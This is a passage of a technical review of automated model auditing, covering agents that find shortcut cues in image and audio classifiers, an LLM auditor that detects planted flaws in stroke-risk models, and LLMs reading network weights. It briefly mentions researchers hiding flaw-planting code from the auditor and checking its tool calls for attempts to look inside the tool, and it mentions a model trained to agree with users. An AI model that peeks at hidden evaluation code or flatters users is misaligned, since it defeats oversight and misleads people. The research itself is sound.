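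They also tried MAIA on a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had its own type of background. MAIA examined 50 of the 512 neurons in the final layer and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier trained on the same skewed data but using only those neurons was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and an average of 70.5% for random sets of 22 neurons. For whole classifiers, though, the paper gives only examples of the biases MAIA found and no success rate. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs supervision because it can favour its first idea or draw conclusions from too few images.

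Researchers still use agents like this. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, gives one up to 25 rounds of experiments to label a visual concept.

### Making the agent check its answer

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) addresses the problem of stopping too early. Its agent, SAIA, works like MAIA until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the detector prefers birds on beaches". A separate language model then writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images are supposed to contain a bird. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten rounds costs about $3.

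To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with planted reliances of 18 types, including colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They didn't train these detectors to have shortcuts. Each one combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the planted attribute. If *O*(*x*) is the object detector's score for an image that contains the object, the combined score is

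$$s(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

With *α* = 0.9, a bird that scores 0.80 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere. With *α* = 0.5, it scores 0.40. (The paper describes *α* itself as the multiplier, but it also says that higher values mean stronger reliance, which only works with 1 − *α*.)

Li and colleagues rated each description by how often it correctly predicted whether a new image would score high or low. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and ended up better than those from MAIA or a MILAN-style method. Some improvement is to be expected, because SAIA uses nearly the same measure to decide whether to continue. But SAIA also beat the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, chosen by that measure, so the feedback seems to help more than extra attempts alone would.

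The gain looks smaller when GPT-4 compares the descriptions with the true reliance. For strong reliances, it preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competing method (50% would mean no difference). Neither measure shows how many of the 130 reliances SAIA got right. The benchmark also includes no unbiased detectors as controls, and SAIA's instructions describe its task as revealing biases, so the results don't show how often it would report a bias in a detector that has none.

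SAIA did worse when the planted reliance went against a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit which hypotheses it generates. This weakness is worrying in an auditor because people are also likely to miss cues they don't expect.

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors with two planted cues each. Five needed both cues for a full score, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both cues in four of these, and MAIA in none. The other five gave a full score for either cue, and SAIA found both cues in one of them and neither in three. These detectors are harder because removing one cue has no effect while the other is present. For example, a wooden bench still gets a full score after an edit takes it off the beach. SAIA concluded that one such detector preferred "traditional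 park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one cue, which could explain only one of the four failures.

SAIA also tested two widely used models. It reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In generated images, pedestrians scored 0.54 on average with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. The gap was wider in real photographs, where they scored 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. If crosswalks cause this gap, it matters for self-driving cars, which must also detect people who cross elsewhere. But the real photographs with and without crosswalks showed different scenes, and pedestrians away from crosswalks may also have been smaller or partly hidden, which could lower their scores.

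The results are less convincing for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Real pictures of teachers scored 0.25 when they included the reported cue, a classroom, and 0.23 when they didn't. The gap for wine glasses was only 0.01. A classroom also makes a picture a better match for "teacher", so CLIP's makers may have wanted it to rely on classrooms to some extent.

### Finding the sounds behind a decision

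An agent like SAIA has to guess a cue before testing it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, instead start from the parts of a recording that affect the target's decision. They divide each clip into 100-millisecond segments, mask different combinations of segments, and record how the output changes. They then fit a simple model that predicts the output based on which segments are masked, which shows how much each segment matters. They keep the most important segments, roughly a tenth of the clip, and silence the rest.

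Six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, then caption what is left. A text-only language model reads each captioner's descriptions of 30 clips from a class and extracts five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. A concept stays on the list if the descriptions from at least three of the six captioners support it. A person then reads the list and judges which concepts do not belong on it.

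The researchers tested this on classifiers for five kinds of sound. For each kind, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained a companion sound, such as applause with laughter, and another on clips without it. They counted the first classifier as having learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse on test clips without the companion sound.

| Target sound | Companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts found |
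|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
| Bird | wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car | male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Dog | clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall here is the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds. The other clips are the same in both tests, so recall for the target sound fell by twice the difference in the table, or about 54 percentage points for liquids.

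Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly named it for three of them. The method described wind as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify the wind.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their test could hardly have produced many. The clips for the clean applause classifier contained no laughter, so the captioners had none to detect. The dog classifier is a better control because its clips did contain clocks, and the method correctly left them out. The scoring also ignores any extra concepts the method lists. For the clean applause classifier, these included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise", and more captioners supported "beep" than "applause". The "explosion" was applause, and the "beep" was probably music that the masking had cut short. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to investigate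 all three.

The method also can't tell which of several simultaneous sounds the classifier is using. People often laugh and clap together, so a caption might mention the laughter in a segment when the classifier is using the applause. But once a caption mentions laughter, the auditor can test the classifier on clips of applause without laughter.

### What a name adds to a heat map

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) groups heat maps to find shortcuts without a language model. The auditor must first name a suspected attribute, such as gender in a hair colour classifier, and then train two more models on balanced data, one to predict hair colour and one to predict gender.

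For each image, the method ranks regions by how much they matter to each of the three models. Let *u* be the ranking for the target, *v* for the gender model and *w* for the balanced hair-colour model. Linear regression removes the part of *u* and *v* that *w* can predict, and the method correlates what is left:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\right)$$

A high correlation means the target and the gender model emphasise the same regions for reasons unrelated to hair colour. The method then calculates each region's contribution to this correlation and groups images with similar patterns.

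These groups are good for locating errors. The target had trained on 4,500 blond women but only 500 blond men. In one group, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, and the target misclassified nine of the ten. Across five datasets, the 20% of held-out images ranked riskiest using the groups contained far more than 20% of the errors. It is less clear whether the target relies on the marked regions. Covering them often had little effect on accuracy, but Achara and colleagues call these tests inconclusive because covered images are unlike the training data.

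A map can show that a classifier relies on a tie, but not whether it responds to the tie's colour, its shape or the fact that men usually wear ties. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, find words for such features by captioning the images that a classifier gets wrong and extracting common words from the captions. They use CLIP to check whether each word matches the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. On the same collection of celebrity faces, the method produced "man" for blond people whom the classifier had failed to identify as blond, without anyone suggesting gender. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it produced "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees.

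An auditor who can name a cue can describe it to an image generator, look for it in other datasets, or compare it with the brief. Kim and colleagues used CLIP and their keywords to label the training images, then retrained the hair-colour classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, about the same as with human labels (90.0%).

A language model can also turn scattered observations into a more specific hypothesis. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares a classifier's internal representations of images it gets right and wrong, and finds the sentences from captions or radiology reports that best match the difference. GPT-4o reads those sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For collapsed lungs, GPT-4o proposed chest drains, the cue that Zech and colleagues had warned about. The classifier detected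 about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with drains and 31% in those without. However, the repair experiments give the figure without drains as 60.3% before any repair, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *GH-ESD* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that locate or outline objects.

The error-based methods all find correlations with mistakes, so they miss shortcuts that cause no mistakes on the test images. If every test image of a collapsed lung has a drain, the classifier makes no errors that would reveal that it relies on the drain. An agent that generates its own images could in principle test the classifier on a collapsed lung without a drain, if the generator can produce such an image.

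### When an edit changes more than the cue

Image editors are less precise than text editors. The one MAIA used sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed much of the rest of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that asking the editor to replace an object, such as a bow tie with a plain shirt, was more reliable than asking it to remove one.

A generator can also have the same bias as the target. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relies on men, all these pictures score high and nothing suggests that gender matters. They replaced "person" in SAIA's prompts with "man" or "woman" in different proportions. SAIA still found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. This test covered only one detector and an attribute that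 auditors routinely check. In another test, they blanked half of the prompts so that the generator drew unrelated pictures, and SAIA caught the problem in 80% of those cases. Pictures that are only slightly wrong are probably harder to catch.

People can check the edits. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits faces to change their apparent gender, filters the results, and asks annotators whether the intended attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. A control edit would also help, such as an equally large change that leaves the beach in place, but SAIA isn't instructed to make one.

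Another option is to avoid generators. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) takes evidence that the classifier treats as decisive in similar images and inserts it into a healthy image until the prediction changes. The result may look medically absurd, but that doesn't matter if the goal is to find what the classifier responds to. Someone still has to work out what the inserted evidence shows.

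### When the caption leaves out the cue

Captioners describe what people usually mention. All five that Kim and colleagues tried produced obvious keywords such as "man" and "beach", but only one produced "lake". They warn that captioners trained on web images may not describe medical or satellite images usefully. For chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues likewise got better results with real radiology reports than with machine-written descriptions. But even a good report may omit the cue a classifier relies on. Radiologists write about the patient, so they mention a chest drain but have little reason to mention a metal token in the corner of the image.

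*ViG-Bias* (2024) uses heat maps to direct the captioner to the regions that influenced the classifier, much as Bolaños and colleagues silence everything but the important segments. This would help with the token, as long as the captioner can recognise one. A captioner can also repeat an error whenever a certain visual cue is present, and an auditor could easily mistake this pattern for a shortcut in the target classifier. *Symbal* (2026) looks for such errors.

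Taking a vote among several captioners guards against one model's hallucinations, but it can also remove the right answer. Only one of Bolaños and colleagues' six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, so the final list just had "continuous sound". It would be safer to test the minority suggestions too.

### Cues without a ready name

Some cues are hard to put into words. When Kim and colleagues tested a classifier on images with artificial frost, their method returned the keyword "window", because the images looked like views through a frosted window. An auditor who took this keyword literally would test the classifier on pictures of windows and find nothing wrong.

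Differences between scanners or laboratories can be even harder to describe, because they may affect the whole image slightly. Achara and colleagues studied a tumour classifier trained on tissue images in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis. A separate model could tell the two groups of hospitals apart with 91% accuracy, so the images contained information about which group they came from. But the heat maps were mostly diffuse and highlighted no particular feature.

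The planted tests of MAIA and SAIA don't measure whether an agent can find such cues. The researchers needed an existing model that could detect each cue they planted, so they chose things that are easy to name, such as a colour, a setting or a person's gender. An agent could do well on all 130 of Li and colleagues' detectors and still be unable to describe a scanner's noise.

In these cases, it may be easier to name where the images came from than what they look like. Ghosh and colleagues gave a language model the patient data and file headers that accompany mammograms, and it found a 10-point accuracy gap between images stored with two different greyscale conventions, one of which reverses black and white. Zech and colleagues had found a similar inversion at Mount Sinai only by going through X-rays by hand. The two groups of mammograms may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove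 that the classifier relies on the convention. But this is easy to test, because a program can invert an image exactly without changing anything else.

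## Auditing a prediction model by queries alone

A model that predicts risk from a table of patient data is easier to query precisely than an image classifier. An auditor can raise a patient's age from 70 to 80 and leave every other input unchanged, without relying on an image editor. Choosing which patients to try is hard, because even 25 inputs allow far more combinations than anyone can test, and a fault may affect only a few of them.

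### Readable models and known functions

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited risk scores without a language model. They fitted a surrogate, a simpler formula that reproduces the score's outputs, and fitted a second model of the same form to actual outcomes. Differences between the two suggest where the score departs from those outcomes. They first tried this on a published score for the chance that a person stopped by police has a weapon. The score gives three points for a suspicious object and one point for each of two other signs. The surrogate recovered these point values and gave no weight to the other inputs. On COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, the comparison suggested that the score rated women as riskier than their outcomes warranted.

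Both of their models were additive, meaning that each input, or pair of inputs, makes a separate contribution that a person can graph. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 such graphs as text, one at a time, and asked for anything surprising. GPT-4 pointed out that one model's predicted risk of death from pneumonia fell at extremely high heart rates, although a racing heart is usually a bad sign in severe illness.

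These graphs use log-odds, the scale on which many risk models add up their evidence. For a probability *p*,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Even careful readers can misread the scale. GPT-4 converted the contribution of an 82-year-old's age, 0.29, into a 57.2% chance of death, and Lengerich and colleagues marked the answer as correct. Log-odds of 0.29 do correspond to a probability of 57.2%, but here 0.29 is only what age adds to the model's baseline. If the baseline risk is 10%, its log-odds are −2.20, and adding 0.29 gives −1.91, a risk of about 13%.

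Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how well GPT-4 read the graphs. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. They also swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 changed its description to match and called the result counterintuitive, so it was reading the graph and not just recalling history. The older GPT-3.5 was less trustworthy. When Lengerich and colleagues asked it about the pneumonia model without giving it the model, it still listed five surprises.

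Auditing a model by reading it works only if the model has a readable form. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could answer questions about a fitted model from its printed text alone, such as what it would predict for a given input. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for a linear regression but only 17% for TabPFN, a neural network that was the most accurate of the 16 standard models they tried. They then had coding agents design new models. One nearly matched TabPFN's accuracy, and GPT-4o passed 71% of the tests for it. But an auditor can rarely choose the target's form, and a hospital that buys a commercial risk model may receive only its predictions.

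*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) had already tested language models in that position. Its benchmark contains over 2,000 functions with known descriptions. A language model runs each function on inputs of its choice and then describes it. GPT-4 did best but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss small regions where the function behaved differently. It could also misreport its own data. One function stayed at 9.7, dropped sharply, and levelled off at 0.7 as its input increased. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but placed the drop between −6 and 0.

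Some failures came from a narrow search. When GPT-4 had to name the concept that a function responded to, it succeeded 56% of the time starting from its own guesses and 89% of the time starting from ten example words, two of which were related to the concept.

### Flaws planted in stroke models

In 2023, Lengerich and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time could directly explain neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on targets that included both.

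Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and neurological signs. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (the additive type that GPT-4 had read), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995, and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing. Each model came in two versions, one to predict death within six months and one to predict death or dependency. The eight models were about equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.789 to 0.794.

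Liu and Yang kept these eight as clean controls and made three flawed copies of each. If *f*(*x*) is the clean model's log-odds for patient *x*, the flawed copy returns *f*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*), where *δ* takes one of three forms:

$$\delta(x) = \begin{cases} -1 \text{ if } x \text{ is in the chosen subgroup, otherwise } 0 & \text{(under-predicted subgroup)} \\ -2\,\big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\big) & \text{(reversed risk factor)} \\ \pm 1 \text{ if } x_j > c, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{(implausible step)} \end{cases}$$

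In one neural network that predicted death, the subgroup was women with hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision. They made up 8% of the training patients. About 21.5% of the later patients died, but the network would predict a risk of only 9.2% for a woman in this subgroup whose actual risk was 21.5%.

For a reversed risk factor, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the same patient with the factor at its reference value. Suppose drowsiness raises a patient's log-odds from −0.4 to 0.5. The flawed copy subtracts 1.8, twice the difference, and returns −1.3, so drowsiness now lowers the log-odds by 0.9 instead of raising them. A step makes the log-odds jump at a cut point *c* of one input *x<sub>j</sub>*. For example, one model that predicts death subtracted 1 from the log-odds of everyone over 78.

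These flaws are less natural than the one that Nusrat and Nusrat's radiotherapy networks learned in training. Here a program added the flaw to the output, so the right answer is known exactly, but the auditor must not be able to see the program. Shortly before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that their tool's error messages would have displayed the code that added the flaw. They fixed this, and a later search of all 1,219 tool calls found no attempt to look inside the tool.

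GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It was told the kind of model, the outcome being predicted and the meaning of each input. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients Astra made up. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it listed three kinds of problem to report, which matched the three kinds of planted flaw. A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

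### What the auditor does with its queries

Liu and Yang prescribed no search procedure, so the auditor had to design its own. An auditor first needs a set of patients to query, and a single tool call can cover a whole table of them. Choosing values at random would be a mistake because many combinations are impossible. Four of the yes-or-no inputs record the type of stroke, and at most one can be yes for any patient. A patient also can't be both drowsy and unconscious, or have an infarct visible on a scan without having had the scan. If an auditor set these inputs by coin flips, about 82% of its patients could not exist.

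Adding noise to real records causes similar trouble. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, did this with US census data and found that about 73% of the resulting records had impossible values, such as negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not help. Testing a clinical model on impossible patients can fill an audit with problems that no real patient would encounter.

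The auditor then fits a surrogate to the target's answers. In this study, the surrogate had to take the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_m \gamma_m \max(x_{j_m} - k_m,\, 0) + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

The β terms give each input a straight-line effect. Each γ term is zero until the input passes a point *k*, such as age 75, where it bends the line. The θ terms let the effect of one input depend on another.

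Subgroup flaws appear as departures from a simpler surrogate without the θ terms. Suppose that the neural network above gives these average log-odds:

| | No hemianopia | Hemianopia |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Women | −0.9 | −1.3 |

Hemianopia raises the log-odds by 0.6 in men and lowers them by 0.4 in women. The difference is −1.0, exactly the planted shift.

The leftover error of an additive surrogate understates a shift specific to one subgroup. If the four groups are the same size, the surrogate predicts −1.05 for women with hemianopia, and the leftover error is only −0.25 because the surrogate attributes the rest of the shift to sex and hemianopia separately. Liu and Yang had planned to judge subgroups by this error but changed the measure before the first run. They instead add an indicator for the subgroup to the additive fit and use its coefficient, which is −1.0 in this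 example.

The other two flaws need simpler searches. The auditor can find a reversal by switching a risk factor on and off in many patient records and averaging the change in the model's prediction. It can find a step by increasing age or blood pressure a little at a time and looking for a jump in the prediction.

The auditor's reply ends with a machine-readable block containing the surrogate and a list of problems. For a subgroup, the auditor states the conditions and the size of the departure. The report counts as finding the flaw if the departure is −0.5 or lower and the reported and planted subgroups have a Jaccard index of at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the patients who are in either subgroup are in both. For a step, the auditor must name the input, place the cut close to the real one, and get the sign right. For a reversal, it only has to name the risk factor.

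### Twenty-three flaws out of 24

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models and listed it first in 68 of them. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the results are better counted as 23 successes in 24 tests. The auditor could find a flaw even when it affected few patients. For example, reversing the effect of unconsciousness changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, and all three runs found it.

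The auditor missed one reversal, in the logistic regression for death. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are, raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 on average in the clean model and lowered them by the same amount in the flawed copy. This was the smallest reversed effect, as the others were between 0.44 and 1.75. Size may not fully explain the miss, because the auditor did find a reversal of atrial fibrillation that changed the affected patients' log-odds by 0.63 on average, only slightly more than the 0.58 change for visuospatial disorder. Visuospatial disorder also tends to accompany other signs of a severe stroke, which the model counts separately. An ordinary regression can give one of several overlapping inputs a small negative effect, so the auditor may not have thought this one worth reporting.

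The surrogates were also accurate. Liu and Yang measured their faithfulness by *R*², the share of the variation in the target's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

The auditor's surrogates averaged 0.976, and a standard surrogate fitted by the researchers averaged 0.959. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, at 0.941. On the two clean neural networks, the auditor scored 0.951 with access to the weights and 0.947 through queries alone.

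But the auditor's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the researchers'. A clinician can't quickly understand a formula that long, although a program can test it.

A surrogate can have a high *R*² and still miss the flaw. The researchers' surrogate had no term for any of the eight planted subgroups, but its *R*² was at least 0.904 for every model. The overall error is an average, so a small group of patients contributes little to it. Burger found the same problem with surrogates that explain a target's behaviour around one input. The surrogates' squared error was 0.109 close to that input, about twice the average of 0.054 over the whole region.

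Liu and Yang also wrote a baseline script. It searches combinations of up to three conditions for subgroups that depart from the additive fit, checks the sign of each established risk factor, and looks for the largest jump in each continuous input. The script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed a check on the target.

This comparison favours the script. The researchers wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it the list of established risk factors, while the auditor had to supply the medical knowledge and devise the search itself. The script also measures problems in the same way as the check, so its reports were almost certain to pass. It still took some work to get right, since an earlier version found no planted subgroups in a test on simulated outcomes. The auditor had help too, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem. The study therefore does not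 show how well the auditor would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about, and finding such flaws would be the main reason to use a general model instead of a script.

### A long list of small problems

The auditor reported 1,132 problems, far more than the number of planted flaws. Liu and Yang had set a rule in advance for checking each report against the target. A reported step or subgroup passed if the effect was at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a direction problem passed if the risk factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 655 (60%) failed, though they had expected at most 10% to fail.

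After seeing the results, they sorted the failures by what the target actually did:

| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but under 0.25 | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. The small steps had a median size of 0.15, which would move a risk of 21.5% to about 24%. They were all in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by design. The category had no minimum size, and one in eight of these steps was under 0.05. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average. Liu and Yang could not find what the remaining 164 reports (15% of the checkable ones) described in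 the target, although some may be true for a particular patient the auditor had invented.

Reports of direction problems were the least reliable. Of 113 such reports, 91 failed and 22 passed. The auditor found a planted reversal in 21 runs, which accounts for at least 21 of the 22 that passed. A clinician would probably take a report of this kind seriously, since it would mean that the model treats a known danger sign as protective.

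The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Some of these reports were correct, because models trained on real patients have irregularities that nobody planted. But the first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the model did not have that problem at all. The instructions may have encouraged long lists, because they told the auditor to leave an answer empty only if that was its best estimate. They came from *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the same researchers' study of simulated networks.

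The order of the list is still useful when combined with a check. Checking only the first problem listed would have confirmed a problem in at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models and in 6 of the 24 runs on clean ones.

### A faithful account of noise

The prompt also asked for relationships the auditor would not have expected from medical knowledge, since a model trained on thousands of patients might have learned something new. The auditor reported 601 of these across the eight clean models. Liu and Yang tested each one in the later patients with a regression that adjusted for all 25 inputs. A relationship held if its effect had the predicted sign and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

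They compared the auditor with three sources of proposals that need no language model: a scan that ran regressions on the training data and kept the strongest candidates, the strongest interactions in each target, and random pairs of inputs. They also applied the same test to the training data to see whether this would filter out the weak proposals.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the test on training data | Of those, held in later patients |
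|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the target | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The auditor beat chance by only about as much as a list of each target's strongest interactions did. The scan's 28% looks much better partly because its list is shorter and contains only its strongest candidates. After the test on the training data, the auditor and the scan were about equal, and they had found mostly the same relationships. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of the auditor's held, and 16 of those were also on the scan's list.

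Some of the relationships that failed may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. However, only 103 of the 601 passed even in the patients the models were trained on. A flexible model fits many small irregularities in its training data, and an accurate description of the model will include them.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example of the same gap between a model and the world. A linear surrogate for a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs had an *R*² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78.

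The auditor's confidence poorly predicted which relationships would hold. The probabilities it assigned had a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every relationship a 50% chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the relationship held and 0 if it did not.

### The auditor proposes and a program checks

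Liu and Yang recommend having such an auditor propose problems and a program check each one on the target before a person reads it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's similar system for text classifiers, GPT-4o proposes cues and statistical tests filter them. For a risk model, the check is easy to run because it needs only more queries and no outcome data. Checking with the preset rule would have cut the average list from about eleven checkable problems to between four and five.

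The threshold has to come from the brief, because a step of 0.25 in log-odds, which moves a risk of 21.5% to 26%, might change one treatment decision and be irrelevant to another. The check also has to cover the same patients as the claim. The preset rule used only the average across patients, so it rejected 79 reports that were true for some of them. If the auditor had to state which patients each problem affects, the program could test the claim on those patients.

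Checking can only remove wrong reports, so it would not have recovered the visuospatial reversal, which the auditor never proposed. The script did find it, so it makes sense to also run a script for known kinds of flaw and use the general model to look for others.

Checking claims about patients requires outcome data, preferably from patients who were not in the training set, because queries to a model cannot show that a relationship it has learned is true.

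## Reading a small network's weights

On the stroke data, GPT-6 Astra reproduced two neural networks almost as accurately from queries alone as with their weights, even though a network's weights fully determine what it does. In November 2026, several groups of researchers tested how much a language model can learn from the weights themselves.

### Naming a game from its weights

The debate began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four networks to play simplified versions of the video games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They pasted each network's weights, about 17,000 numbers, into a prompt and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra identified all four games without tools. It also repaired a network controlling a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. The car had failed in all 256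 test episodes. After seeing a recording of one failure, Astra rewrote 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 episodes.

The result that drew the most attention involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026), Honnibal objected that Astra had used a completely different method for this result. Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and it could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. By Honnibal's count, Astra read raw weights without code only for the game networks, the car and a few networks that draw shapes.

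Qwen tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra compared texts that looped with texts that didn't, found the weights that contributed most to the difference, and reduced them. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have repaired Qwen the same way.

Astra mostly failed in the experiment most like an audit. Takehi and colleagues trained one of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model to agree with its user, and Astra had to identify the trained copy. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed all four attempts when given only the weights, even though it could run code on them. It identified the right copy in all three pairs when it could also see which words each copy attended to in texts Astra chose, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

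### Why the games were easy to recognise

The game networks were unusually easy to read. Each one sees a 10 × 10 grid through five channels, which the prompt labels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". The first layer has 32 units, so 16,000 of the weights connect a labelled square directly to a unit. Goedecke measured how strongly the first layer responds to each input *j* by combining its 32 weights:

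$$n_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32} W_{ij}^2}$$

These values form a picture when arranged on the grid. For Breakout, the "agent" values are largest in a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the "moving objects" values trace the maze. Drawing the pictures takes three lines of code, and Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from them. Models much smaller than Astra can also do the task. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran a model without tools on a laptop, and it recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in about an hour each.

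Liu and Yang mention a replication by the Alan Turing Institute in which accuracy fell to chance after the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. So the models relied on how the weights were arranged, not only on the rest of the prompt. But shuffling also destroys the pattern in the first-layer weights, so the result doesn't show that the models followed the computation past the first layer.

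*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines whether such reading is just memorisation. It reports that its model used "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning small calculations and existing expectations of what such a network would do, rather than tracing signals through the network. The study is exploratory, but *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) likewise describes frontier models as reading input layers. Astra can't simply have remembered the game networks, since Takehi and colleagues had trained them for the experiment, but knowing what Breakout looks like probably helped.

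### Reading with and without a calculator

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang used relationships that background knowledge could not suggest. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and gave each one ten meaningless laboratory values between 0 and 10, alongside ten clinical facts. They then trained networks to predict death. In some datasets, the log-odds of death rose once the value *l*<sub>3</sub> passed 6. In others, they rose only when *l*<sub>5</sub> and *l*<sub>8</sub> were both high. The added log-odds were

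$$0.9\,\max(l_3-6,\,0) \quad\text{or}\quad 1.6\,\sigma(l_5)\,\sigma(l_8), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-5)}}$$

Astra had to describe each network and write a surrogate for it. Astra got credit for finding the relationship if the surrogate reproduced it in the right direction and with at least half the strength it had in the network.

| Weights | Threshold found, no tools | Interaction found, no tools | Either found, with calculator |
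|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
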